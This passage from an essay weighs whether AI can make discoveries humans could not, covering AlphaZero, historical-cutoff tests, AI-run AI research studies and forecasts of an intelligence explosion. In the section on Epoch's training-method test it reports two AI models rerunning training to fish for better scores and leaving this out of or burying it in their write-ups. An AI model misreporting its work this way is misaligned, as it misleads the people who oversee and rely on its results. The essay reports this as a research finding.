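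This is better evidence than the 2025 test that many possible discoveries remain unmade, because it doesn't depend on people having the idea later. It suggests that scientists concentrate on areas close to past successes and leave equally good candidates nearby untested. But a good calculated score doesn't show that a material works, and closeness in a protein network is weak evidence that a drug helps patients. The suggestions also pair a known substance with a known property, much as Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, and any well-equipped laboratory could test them. They would be neglected or scattered discoveries, so they support only the weak form of the argument.

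### Learning from results instead of people

A system that learns from the results of its own attempts has less reason to stay close to human ideas, even if it started by imitating people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which such systems surprised their developers, including AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go games, then improved by playing against itself. Go players learn from an early age to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. It estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times.

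The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. In 40 days of playing itself, it rediscovered the corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a related program also trained without human games. A strong idea in chess is strong for any player, so very different players can end up with much the same knowledge. Science might work this way too, since every researcher studies the same world.

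### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones. They searched its network for simple patterns of activity that were stronger throughout the preferred continuation, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

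They then applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second required AlphaZero's games to account for the pattern better than grandmasters' games did, which removed 27 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

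| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it seems to waste time. Several moves later, this weakness let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

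The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. There was no control group studying other puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learnt to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they call the study only a proof of concept.

If the improvement was real, some of the world's best players could not find these ideas on their own but began to use them after seeing a few examples. Experts have had a similar experience with several of the AI proofs of 2026. We can't infer from the study how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only those that were easy to teach to another program.

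### Rewarding language models for correct answers

Language models now get some of this kind of training. After learning from text, a model attempts many problems in mathematics and programming. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing the final answer with the correct one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success. An argument no mathematician would have tried earns the same reward as a textbook one if it gives the right answer.

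But the attempts come from a model that was trained on human writing, and training can reward only what the model tries. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of trying an unusual method on each attempt, it has about a 63 per cent chance of trying it at least once in 10,000 attempts, and training can then make the method more common. If the chance is one in a billion, the model will almost certainly not try the method in 10,000 attempts.

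A model can solve this problem by learning in small steps. The one-in-a-billion method might consist of three successive departures from normal practice, each with a one-in-1,000 chance. If each is useful by itself, a model could learn them one after another in a few thousand attempts. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, similarly explains its creativity as an accumulation of millions of tiny discoveries. Even a slightly better strategy wins more games of Go, but two-thirds of a proof may earn nothing, so a model doing research needs easier problems that reward each step separately.

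Training by reward should therefore take language models furthest from human habits in subjects such as mathematics and programming, which have a reliable checker and problems at every level of difficulty. Archaeology lacks both, and checking results in laboratory science is slow and expensive. A bad checker is worse than no checker, because the model will learn to exploit its mistakes.

So far there is more evidence that models combine human methods, as in many of the 2026 proofs, than that they replace those methods with new ones. But according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers "still set the agenda" and "supply the initial strategies", so models may be able to depart further from human methods than their results suggest.

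### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that". 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the training data stops at 1901 and the model would have to come up with what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

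The choice of year matters a great deal. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that a person in a falling lift feels no gravity, and he had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would need for general relativity. A model with this knowledge would start roughly where Einstein was four years before he finished the theory.

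In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but not come up with the assumptions themselves. There were too few observations to infer them statistically, and nobody could deduce them, because they were the starting point. He thinks AI would first need realistic simulations of the physical world to try out ideas in, much as Einstein did when he imagined a falling lift. AI's later successes in mathematics don't refute his argument, since in most cases people had already stated what the model had to prove or disprove.

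Nobody can run the test by telling a modern model to forget the last century, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much that knowledge helps. A model had to decide which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical cases and two invented ones. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with disguised ones, no better than guessing. It still got the disguised version of special relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula.

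Developers therefore have to train a new model on old texts, of which there are few. *Introducing talkie*, an announcement by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford in April 2026, describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. It was the largest model of its kind they knew of. Meta had trained Llama 3 on nearly 60 times as much text two years earlier. A model trained on so little text might fail because it reasons poorly, and such a failure would not show whether imitation limits discovery.

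Later knowledge can also enter the training data through misdated books and modern introductions to old ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, its training data probably includes text written after that date.

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is the most direct attempt at a test like Hassabis's. His model has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), about a quarter as many as talkie. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of his descriptions of the model, the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900, so he also trained a stricter version. He gave it extra training on old physics texts. Then, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he rewarded it for reasoning about experiments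 that contradict nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

Choosing those experiments gives the model a large hint. Physicists in 1900 faced hundreds of small puzzles, most of which turned out not to matter. Hla already knew which ones had overturned the old theories. Even a partial success would therefore show less than it seems to. No model trained only on old texts is known to have produced relativity.

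Passing Hassabis's test would show that a model trained on human writing can leave the lines of research that most people were following at the time. It would not show that AI can make discoveries beyond human reach, since a human made the discovery it tests for. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test that avoids both this limit and the shortage of old texts. Researchers could build artificial worlds with hidden laws and ask AI to find simple theories of them. If AI did well there but found nothing comparable in real physics, perhaps physics has few simple theories left to find.

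Artificial worlds could also show how different AI is from us. Researchers could give the same few hundred worlds to teams of physicists and to a model, with equal time and the same number of experiments, and record who discovered which laws. They could then directly estimate how strongly the difficulty of a discovery for physicists correlates with its difficulty for the model, at least in the kinds of world that people think of building.

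## Can AI find better ways to build AI?

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a better way of training AI lets developers build a more capable model, which can then look for the next improvement. If the new model also finds different problems easy than the last one did, it starts with its own supply of easy discoveries that haven't been made yet. AI research is therefore the field in which discoveries could most directly renew the supply of easy discoveries, which a burst of discoveries needs if it is to last.

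AI could speed up this research by doing what human researchers already do, such as writing code and running experiments, but faster and more cheaply. It could also have ideas that human researchers could not have had. The first might speed up progress a great deal, but only the second would support the strong form of the argument.

### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for it to be in either model's training data. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI, but no internet access. It had to think of a method, write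 the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods over similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from Sol reusing earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

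Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check everything these models reported, which would use up some of the time they save.

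GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Poor execution therefore probably explains some of the shortfall in the main test, and the 15 per cent does not measure only the quality of Sol's ideas.

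The test was harsh in that Epoch chose SDPO because it worked, whereas most human attempts to invent a training method fail. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short. But the score depended on how well a method worked, not on whether it resembled SDPO. A method that no person would have thought of could have earned full marks, but neither model found one.

Many research questions have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The graders rejected both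 of the agents' papers, as MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) also reports. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways.

People who have spent months on a question are well placed to spot a bad answer, but they may be slow to recognise a good one that looks nothing like their own. This design could therefore underrate a mind very different from theirs. Two papers are also a very small sample.

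Anonymous reviewers have judged AI's work more favourably. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, tests it and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. But the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so this shows that the system can produce a competent paper but is little evidence that its ideas were good.

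### Problems with a score

Agents do much better when they get a score after each attempt and can see whether they are getting closer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them in short runs on a single GPU, measured the results on public tests and repeated the process. They were not allowed to make a model imitate a stronger one, which would have been an easy way to reduce the faults.

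They reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' other abilities. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, the agents' methods closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while the researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent.

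This is the best result so far for AI's ideas in AI research, but it comes from comparing the agents' best methods, after many rounds of testing, with the average human idea. Suppose the quality of ideas is normally distributed, with the same average and spread for agents and researchers. The best of 20 agent ideas would still be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average human idea, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The number of attempts alone could therefore explain a large part of the gap. A fairer comparison would let the 28 researchers test and revise their ideas as often as the agents did.

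For a company that wants less deceptive models, an agent that cheaply tries a hundred ideas is just as useful as one that has a single brilliant idea. But trying many ideas is the first kind of speed-up, in which AI does a familiar sort of search more thoroughly.

In an earlier study of the same kind, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method that does as well as training on the correct answers scores 1. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, and Anthropic gave the cost as about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical, but they chose a problem with a clear score, which most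 AI research lacks.

The company Weco applied the same approach to AI agents themselves. In its AIDE² project, one agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another and beat a version that engineers had been tuning for two years, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. Zhao Zhimin (2026) reports in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* that the agent found seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. But Weco has not shown that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement, so the project is only one round of gains so far. Zhao also describes a benchmark called AI4AI-Bench, on which most agents changed things other than the core learning algorithm.

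### Choosing what to work on

An agent with mediocre ideas can succeed if it can test hundreds of them. But when a single experiment costs a million dollars, the agent has to judge in advance which experiment is worth running, an ability researchers call taste.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured research taste with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time, and random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time. On 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25, so the model may have had only slight taste or none.

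However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will work. An AI that saw promise in ideas experts dismiss would score badly on it. But the models' own proposals did not turn out well in Epoch's test or in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which makes this a less convincing explanation for their low scores.

In practice people still make most of these choices, at least at OpenAI. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still set its research priorities. Anthropic, by contrast, in June put the human share of decisions about direction at only a few per cent, according to the news site The Decoder, and described Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because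 a few per cent of the decisions can determine most of the outcome.

### How fast the laboratories are moving

The studies above test AI on selected problems. To find out whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole, outsiders have to look at the companies themselves.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had unusual access to one of them. From August to October 2026 its staff worked inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising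 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help and 1.9 times as fast with it, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.6. The guess is very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The case for a continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

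OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. According to the company's September figures, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

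Success on tasks can double without progress doubling. OpenAI's researchers also each run more experiments than before, but the company has far more computing power than it had in 2025. It warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. A reader commenting on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR makes the same point about product ideas, saying that easier coding lets a team test more of them, but good ones turn up about as often as before.

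METR studied an index of abilities and OpenAI counted finished tasks, so these figures don't show which company AI has helped more. Both measures also favour work with clear criteria for success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of largely software-based tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is extremely fast, but it measures how much known work a model can get through. None of these figures show where the ideas came from. An index would rise just as quickly if human researchers had every idea and AI carried them out twice as fast.

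### Computing power as a limit

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, which takes chips. If AI made thinking and coding nearly effortless, experiments might become the bottleneck. AI systems doing the research would also compete with their own experiments for much the same hardware.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. A common formula in economics assumes that it can do so to some extent:

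progress = (thinking)^(1/3) × (computing for experiments)^(2/3)

The exponents come from a rough guess that leading companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing and a third on researchers. With the number of chips fixed, a thousand times as much thinking would make progress ten times as fast. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, the speed-up formula for bottlenecks applies instead. If thinking is a third of the work, even unlimited thinking would then make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The same spending estimate is therefore consistent with a tenfold speed-up or with one too small for people outside the industry to notice.

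OpenAI has provided some evidence that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and over the following week the computing power used for training experiments on those models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved other experiments onto the free chips, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop, so they evidently had experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

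The opposing argument is that researchers waste most of their experiments. If one in 20 leads to an improvement and better taste could raise that to one in four, the same chips would produce five times as many improvements. The models' poor results on taste therefore make a rapid acceleration less likely. Researchers can also try ideas on small models first, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed only one GPU for each training run. Some discoveries also reduce the compute needed for training, so the same chips can run more experiments.

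METR's findings are some evidence against a strict limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI's contribution of about 1.6 would already be slightly above the ceiling of 1.5, but that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging whether there is a strict limit.

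Experiments could narrow the range. One proposal is to give teams of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves a model. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, computing power would be only a weak limit on progress. Including teams of AI agents would show whether the agents learn more or less from each experiment than people do. Another proposal is to take methods that worked in small training runs and test them in large ones. If most of them fail, small runs can't replace large ones, even for a very clever researcher. A third is to measure how much of the past improvement in AI software came from better training data and how much from better algorithms, because a company may not be able to improve its data by thought alone.

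Only a few companies could afford to run the second experiment at the scale of the leading models. A smaller version may come from OpenRSI, a research community that is building tests in which agents try to improve on human methods for developing models. One task takes 18,432 GPU-hours per run and another takes 20,864, six or seven times as many as Epoch gave its models.

### Has AI found a method that humans could not?

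No public result yet shows AI finding a better way to build AI that people could not have found. Sol's method in Epoch's test relied on earlier methods, and AIDE² beat engineers at the kind of tuning they had been doing for two years. Chen and colleagues' agents beat the ideas of 28 people, but the agents' methods could be neglected discoveries that the same people would have made with as many attempts.

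The best candidate is older and comes from the mathematics that AI depends on. Training a model is largely a matter of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, found a method that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which people had missed for 56 years. Mathematicians soon produced a version that didn't need complex numbers, so they had no trouble understanding the discovery. But saving one multiplication in 49 did not change how companies train AI. AlphaEvolve's more ordinary engineering was more useful. It made one of the operations used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened their training by about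 1 per cent.

The lack of a public example is weaker evidence here than it would be in mathematics, where companies publish their most surprising results to show what their models can do. A training method that no rival's researchers could have found would be extremely valuable while it stayed secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

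## From a burst of discoveries to a lasting acceleration

If superhuman AI started with a large stock of easy discoveries, technological progress would speed up while the AI made them and slow down as they ran out, unless something kept adding more. Forecasters have built models of this process, and most of their disagreements are about the values of a few numbers. A simpler example shows how those numbers affect the outcome.

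### A stock that runs down

Suppose a new AI could easily make 12,800 discoveries that nobody has made, about as many as the equal-strength AI in the toy calculation with a correlation of 0.8. People make 200 discoveries a year. The AI works at a yearly rate equal to half the number left, so it starts at 6,400 a year, or 32 times the human pace, and then slows down:

AI discoveries per year after t years = 6,400 × e^(−0.5t)

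The AI makes about 5,000 discoveries in the first year, 3,100 in the second and 700 in the fifth. After about seven years it makes fewer than 200 a year, and people again make more than it does. By then it has made about 12,400 discoveries, averaging nine times the human pace. People living through those years would reasonably call them a takeoff, but the pace of discovery would return to normal within a decade.

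The 0.5 in the formula is the picking rate, k. It stands for everything that affects how fast the AI can turn easy ideas into finished discoveries, including experiments and trials.

| Picking rate (k) | Starting pace, compared with people | Years until the AI falls below the human pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 times | 23 |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 7 |
| 5 | 320 times | just over 1 |

The AI eventually makes the same 12,800 discoveries in every row, so bottlenecks make the surge longer and milder. If k were 0.01, the AI would start at 128 discoveries a year, fewer than people make, and there would be no takeoff.

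Doubling the stock of discoveries to 25,600 doubles the pace at the start but lengthens the surge by only 1.4 years, because the AI also gets through them faster. Even an enormous stock would therefore not produce a lasting acceleration by itself.

### Refilling the stock

Discoveries can make other discoveries easier. Suppose each one brings m new ones within the AI's easy reach. The first 12,800 then lead to 12,800 × m more, those lead to 12,800 × m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total is:

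all the AI's discoveries = 12,800 / (1 − m)

When m is 0.5, the total doubles to 25,600 and the surge lasts 14 years instead of seven. When m is 0.9, the total is 128,000 and the surge lasts nearly 70 years. When m is exactly 1, the stock never shrinks, and the AI makes 6,400 discoveries a year indefinitely. Progress keeps accelerating only if m is above 1. At 1.1, the pace grows by about 5 per cent a year.

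Nobody has measured m, and it probably changes over time. It must have been well above 1 for a few years after 1925, when quantum mechanics gave physicists many new problems they could solve. Diminishing returns in most older fields suggest that m is usually lower for human researchers.

New AI systems could also add to the stock of easy discoveries. If developers built an AI every two years that was different enough or strong enough to bring another 12,800 discoveries within easy reach, the pace would settle at an average of 6,400 a year, the rate at which new discoveries became available. It would jump to about 10,000 a year with each new AI and fall to about 3,700 before the next. Progress would stay far above the human pace, but it would not keep accelerating unless each new AI added more discoveries than the last or the gaps between new AIs shortened.

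It would be hard to tell early on which of these was happening. With no renewal, the pace falls by only 22 per cent in the first six months, and a company could hide that by spending more on computing.

### When AI improves itself

New AI systems might arrive faster and faster if each one helped build the next. In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to explain when this would happen. One AI, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

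Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Now suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Those doublings take one and a half months and just over one month. If the pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months, so something would have to stop it.

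Research gets harder in both cases. What matters is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, r, which they call the returns to software research:

r = the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles

In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when progress slows down and 1.7 when it speeds up. When r is exactly 1, the workforce grows just fast enough to make up for the harder problems, so the doublings come at a steady pace.

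Computer chips show that r can be far above 1 even in a field where discoveries are getting much harder. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Dividing the second number of doublings by the first gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7, based on the cost of computing. If chips had been able to design and manufacture their successors without help, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

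For AI software, the best data concern programs that recognise images. Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4 for them, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. After allowing for a fixed supply of chips, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between about 0.5 and 2, so progress could speed up or slow down.

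Progress could be very fast for a while even if r were below 1. If software first doubled in a month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used r to forecast how large a software intelligence explosion would be. Forethought's model starts when AI can do all the work of AI research. It assumes that developers can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and that the supply of chips then stays fixed. The main equation is:

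improvement in software per year = constant × (thinking^α × chips^(1−α))^λ × software^(1−β)

Because AI does all the thinking, the amount of thinking grows in proportion to the quality of the software. The exponent α is the weight of thinking compared with experiments, which need chips. The exponent λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Together they determine r:

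r = λ × α / β

Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. At that value, better software raises the supply of useful thinking slightly faster than it makes the next improvement harder to find. The model also requires estimates of how much research speeds up at the start and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. As software approaches those limits, r falls steadily to zero.

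| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from extra parallel researchers (λ × α) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The value in the last row determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. At 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.23 times as fast.

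Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. AI made more than three years of progress within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and more than ten years of progress in about 20 per cent. It made the same gains within four months in about 40 and 10 per cent of runs, respectively. A year of progress means the amount made in a recent year, and they assume that better software and more chips contributed equally to it. Software alone therefore has to advance six times as fast as it did then to produce three years of progress in one.

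These forecasts are about AI itself, not technology in general. They also start from full automation, so they can't be tested against the roughly 1.6-fold speed-up that AI appears to have given Anthropic in 2026, when people still did part of the research.

The middle values would produce something closer to a surge than an explosion. The model's formulas give about four years of AI progress in the first year, but progress would speed up for less than five months and peak only about 30 per cent above its starting pace. It would then slow, and after about two and a half years software would be improving at its old rate again. Nearly all the acceleration in this case comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over the research, and very little comes from AI improving itself. A sustained explosion would need a higher r and more distant limits.

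A reader of Forethought's forecast found much the same when working out where the 20 per cent came from. Ten years of progress in one year requires r to be above 1 and the limits to be more than ten years of progress away. Each condition has a probability of roughly 60 per cent, so the chance of both is about a third. Progress also slows near the limits, which lowers the chance to about a fifth.

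The distance to the limits is the least certain number in the model. Davidson and Houlden guessed that the first AI able to do all AI research would need 100 to a million times as much computing to learn as a human brain does, and that the best possible software would learn 10,000 to ten billion times as efficiently as a brain. Another reader asked why one of the factors behind the second guess was 3 to 30 and not 300 or three million. Davidson agreed that this factor was especially poorly grounded and that its range should have been much wider. When he raised the upper end of the second guess a million-fold, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, because in most runs the limits were already more than three years of progress away.

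### Counting a smarter researcher as extra copies

The model measures software by how many equally good AI researchers it could run on the same chips. When better software makes the AI smarter instead, Davidson and Houlden convert the gain into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. For example, if a smarter AI speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software.

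This conversion has a large effect on r. The table shows how they got from the data on image recognition to their middle value.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition programs | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| Other improvements, made after the main training | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for methods suited to ever larger computers | 1.7 |
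| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The second step doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without this doubling, the remaining steps would bring r to about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate, which ignores gains in intelligence, puts r at 1 to 2, but it leaves out the last three steps in the table. So the model's prediction of accelerating progress depends on how much more productive greater intelligence makes a researcher.

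The August 2025 comment objected to this part of the model because the data behind it come from researchers with human abilities. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI rather than more copies. He said he had tried to account for this by measuring the value of a small gain in ability and assuming that each further gain of the same size is worth as much.

In his example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average is worth three average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Each further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, so making progress ten times as fast takes between five and six standard deviations. A genius that far above average would be worth about 500 average researchers.

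Davidson said that in reality, perhaps no number of average researchers could do what the genius does. But the model also assumes that adding copies never stops helping, which is an error in the opposite direction. He hoped the two errors would roughly cancel. They do cancel if each gain in intelligence is worth as much as the last.

Davidson then worked out that his middle values implied that training an AI with ten times as much effective compute would make its research about four times as fast. A second estimate gave only 2.2 times. It was based on a survey in which researchers at AI companies estimated how much more top experts achieve than typical ones, and on another forecaster's guess at how much compute separates the two levels. After three tenfold increases, research would be 64 times as fast under the first figure but only about 11 times as fast under the second. Davidson called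 this part of the model a big source of uncertainty.

Davidson also thought the comment might be right that intelligence is worth more above the human range than within it. The most intelligent researcher in a field can solve some problems that are too hard for everyone else, so nobody has solved them already, whereas the tenth-best researcher has to look for discoveries that nine better people have missed. He suggested comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, and guessed that the gap would be larger than his estimates implied.

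Comparing the best researcher in a field with the tenth-best would be useful but difficult. Famous researchers attract better students and more money, which makes them look more productive than their ability alone would. Each field also has only one best researcher, so luck matters a great deal. Most importantly, the best and tenth-best researchers are both human and probably find much the same problems easy. The comparison would therefore show the value of greater ability, but little about the value of finding different problems easy.

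In a model that counts researchers by their strength, an AI that is as strong as a human but has a different profile, like the one in the toy calculation, would count as another human-level researcher. One way to include that AI's discoveries is to lower β, since each new kind of mind would find the next improvements easier than the data on humans suggest. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.15, for example, would raise r from 1.2 to 2. But nobody knows how much to lower it, and a developer's next AI may have much the same profile as the last.

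Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they leave out entirely new forms of progress. They also leave out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. Very large and very small explosions are therefore both more likely than their results suggest.

### The weight of computing power

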